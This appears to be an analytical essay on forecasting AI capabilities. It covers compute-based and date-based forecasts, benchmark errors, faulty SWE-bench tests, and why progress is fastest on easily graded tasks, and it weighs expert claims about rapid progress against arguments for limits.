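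Current training combines different horizon lengths. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating the computation separately for each phase of training, with a horizon of one token for text prediction and a longer one for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it does not attempt the estimate. A harness complicates the estimate further, because a notepad or a checking procedure can let a model complete longer tasks without further training.

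Cotra's own forecast had a median of 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her with foreseeing the effect of scaling, but describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* attributes much of the error to a change she did not model. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas earlier generations had used about 100 times their predecessor's, and much of the improvement came from letting the model compute for longer before answering. A commenter there replies that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

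*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also expresses doubt that GPT-5 was built on a much better text-prediction model, and presents this as a sign that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra text prediction. A forecast based on size alone would therefore have missed most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

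### How well computation predicts a score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from training computation or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the score. That measure is either the factor that explains the most variation in scores across a set of benchmarks, or an Elo rating, which rises when users prefer a model's answers to a rival's.

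They fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than computation in both two-step methods, probably because it also captures improvements in training methods. It is also easier for forecasters to use, since companies publish release dates but often don't disclose how much computation they used. But the date doesn't explain why models improve, so a forecast based on it assumes that everything behind past progress, including spending, will keep growing at the same rate.

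Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 54% from models in a simple harness and 87% from the best available setup. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the 87% forecast was a little high. The 54% forecast was far too low, because the same model scored about 74% in a minimal harness on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The team had warned that their method ignored models trained to reason at length, which had since arrived.

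Scores on single tasks are harder to predict than averages. Pimpale and colleagues cite work by David Owen, who found that computation predicts the overall score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on its individual tasks. Some of those scores stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply, as GPT-3's arithmetic scores did. Part of the jump can come from how answers are scored. For example, a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit sum might rise from 60% to 80% to 95%. If only a fully correct answer counts and the errors are independent, its score rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that many apparent jumps become smooth when researchers give credit for partial success.

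If a business plan works only when all ten of its decisions are right, a model could keep failing at it while steadily improving at the individual decisions. An extrapolation from those failures would predict more of them.

Forecasts of time horizons have tended to be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February. Astra's reported horizon in November was a working week, or about 40 hours. This was around the forecast's 80th percentile with a month left in the year, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

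*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how models' time horizons would change if spending on computation grew more slowly. OpenAI's research computation and its models' time horizons both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. In the paper's model, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of computation, so if computation took twice as long to double, horizons would too. But any two quantities that grow exponentially give straight lines on a logarithmic plot, so only a real slowdown in the growth of computation would show whether one drives the other.

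Even a perfect forecast of a model's score on SWE-bench Verified would not show how much of that score reflects programming skill. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500 in the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%, less than the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast for AI. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

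A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points out that people, unlike models, keep going for years. A forecast of a ten-year time horizon could come true without any system having pursued a goal for ten years.

### What a computer can mark

A common explanation for the uneven progress is that AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the work. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a program can check proofs or run software millions of times at almost no cost. People cannot judge at that scale whether a research question was worth asking. If this explanation is right, AI should improve faster at mathematics and software than at understanding people or choosing research questions.

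In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Redwood Research estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Redwood had expected it to be four times as long. In two projects that would take people three to 30 years, agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work after an hour or two of human guidance on goals and metrics. On an AI research task that called for good ideas, they made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week of work, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Redwood also finds that models' judgement in unclear cases improves much more slowly than their general skill as agents. These estimates come from one organisation, which used its own harness and kept the tasks secret.

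The usual argument is that automatic marking helps developers train a model. Redwood adds that it also helps the finished model at work. An agent can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until they pass, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the project. Redwood divides tasks into three groups: those the agent can check for itself, those only the developer can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It sees a much larger drop in performance between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If this is right, an agent may benefit more from being able to check its own work while it runs than from having been trained on work that a computer could mark.

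Another explanation, from a commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, is that large software projects are easy to split into pieces and delegate, so the real horizon may be a few days or a week instead of months or years. If so, more reinforcement learning would help less with long tasks that are harder to split.

Several results from 2026 fit the argument about marking. The most impressive discoveries were proofs, and computers had checked many of them. By contrast, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

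A lack of automatic scoring cannot explain why the newer models in Peng's studies were no better than GPT-4.1 at predictions about particular people, because a computer can easily score those predictions. A more likely explanation is that developers have little reason to train for this task and little suitable data. Results from simulated businesses are also hard to explain this way. A bank balance provides an automatic score, yet the best model on Vending-Bench 2 earns about a quarter of what the benchmark's makers think possible. There, the score comes at the end of a simulated year and does not show which decision was the mistake.

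A narrower claim therefore fits better. Progress is fastest where answers are easy to grade, the results come quickly and show what went wrong, and developers can produce as many new problems as they like. Software meets all these conditions, as does much of mathematics once someone has stated the problem. A simulated business is easy to score, but the score comes late. Predictions about a particular person, such as Anna, are easy to grade, but developers can't produce new cases at will. There is no agreed way to grade the choice of a research question.

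Researchers could test this by training a model on the held-back answers of about 100,000 volunteers and then evaluating it on people not in the training data. If its correlation across people rose quickly, the lag would have come from too little training on this task. If the correlation stayed near 0.2, the earlier answers probably do not contain enough information about new situations, and no amount of training on held-back answers would help.

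### Expectations of rapid progress

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate is based on ratings produced by Anthropic's own models.

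Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has presented the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He expects OpenAI to reach it through better algorithms and much longer thinking time. In September OpenAI said it had reached the preceding stage, a "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities.

These forecasts depend mostly on new scientific ideas, less on planning, and hardly at all on understanding particular people. They also require less originality than the word "researcher" suggests. Redwood Research believes that much progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting work, so fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up considerably. It puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, and admits that its estimate changes when it reconsiders.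 A large speed-up is possible without the last steps, in which a system decides what is worth investigating, but full automation requires them.

It is an additional assumption that faster AI research would also lead to long-term planning and deep understanding of people. A hundred thousand automated researchers might invent a way to learn from much less data, which would help with both. But they would still have to wait a year to see how a café's first year turns out, and they couldn't read diaries that people keep private.

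OpenAI's estimated success rate for agents working without help on its four-to-eight-hour research tasks more than doubled from March to October. This seems to contradict Ramez Naam, a critic of METR's chart, who asked in September where the promised acceleration was and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His broader point is stronger. The tasks measure how well agents carry out research that somebody else has chosen, and a rising success rate may not speed up discovery if choosing the research is the bottleneck.

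### Expectations of limits

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that predicting text does not give a system a good enough model of the world to foresee the results of its own actions. This is mainly a claim about planning. The results on planning puzzles rule out its strongest form, because a language model can now nearly match specialised planning software on fully described problems. They do not show whether such a model can foresee consequences that nobody has written down, which is closer to what LeCun means.

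Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has estimated that human-level AI is about a decade away. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, he stresses that models do not keep learning from experience as a new employee would. This matters for planning over months and for getting to know a person over years. Notes and stored records are a partial substitute, but some agents in YC-Bench wrote down a sound rule and then ignored it, which suggests that storing an experience is different from learning from it.

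The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that models learn less efficiently from reinforcement learning than from text prediction. Text prediction corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it one pass or fail after hours of work. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* estimates that reinforcement learning is 1,000 to a million times less efficient. Longer tasks make this worse, so progress in long-term planning should slow first. The measured trends showed no slowdown by September 2026, but it is too early to count this against Ord's forecast, which covers 2027 onward.

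The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions. The experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050, though medians do not multiply exactly.

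The panel's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. That includes scientists, company managers and psychotherapists, so the forecast date depends on whichever of Finnveden's three abilities AI systems acquire last. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about AI research and still choose 2050 because they expect AI to take that long to outperform psychotherapists.

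The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect higher benchmark scores sooner, but a weaker reason to bring forward the date for every occupation. The panel could be predicting far too little progress in mathematics and software and still be about right on how long it will take a machine to understand a patient well.
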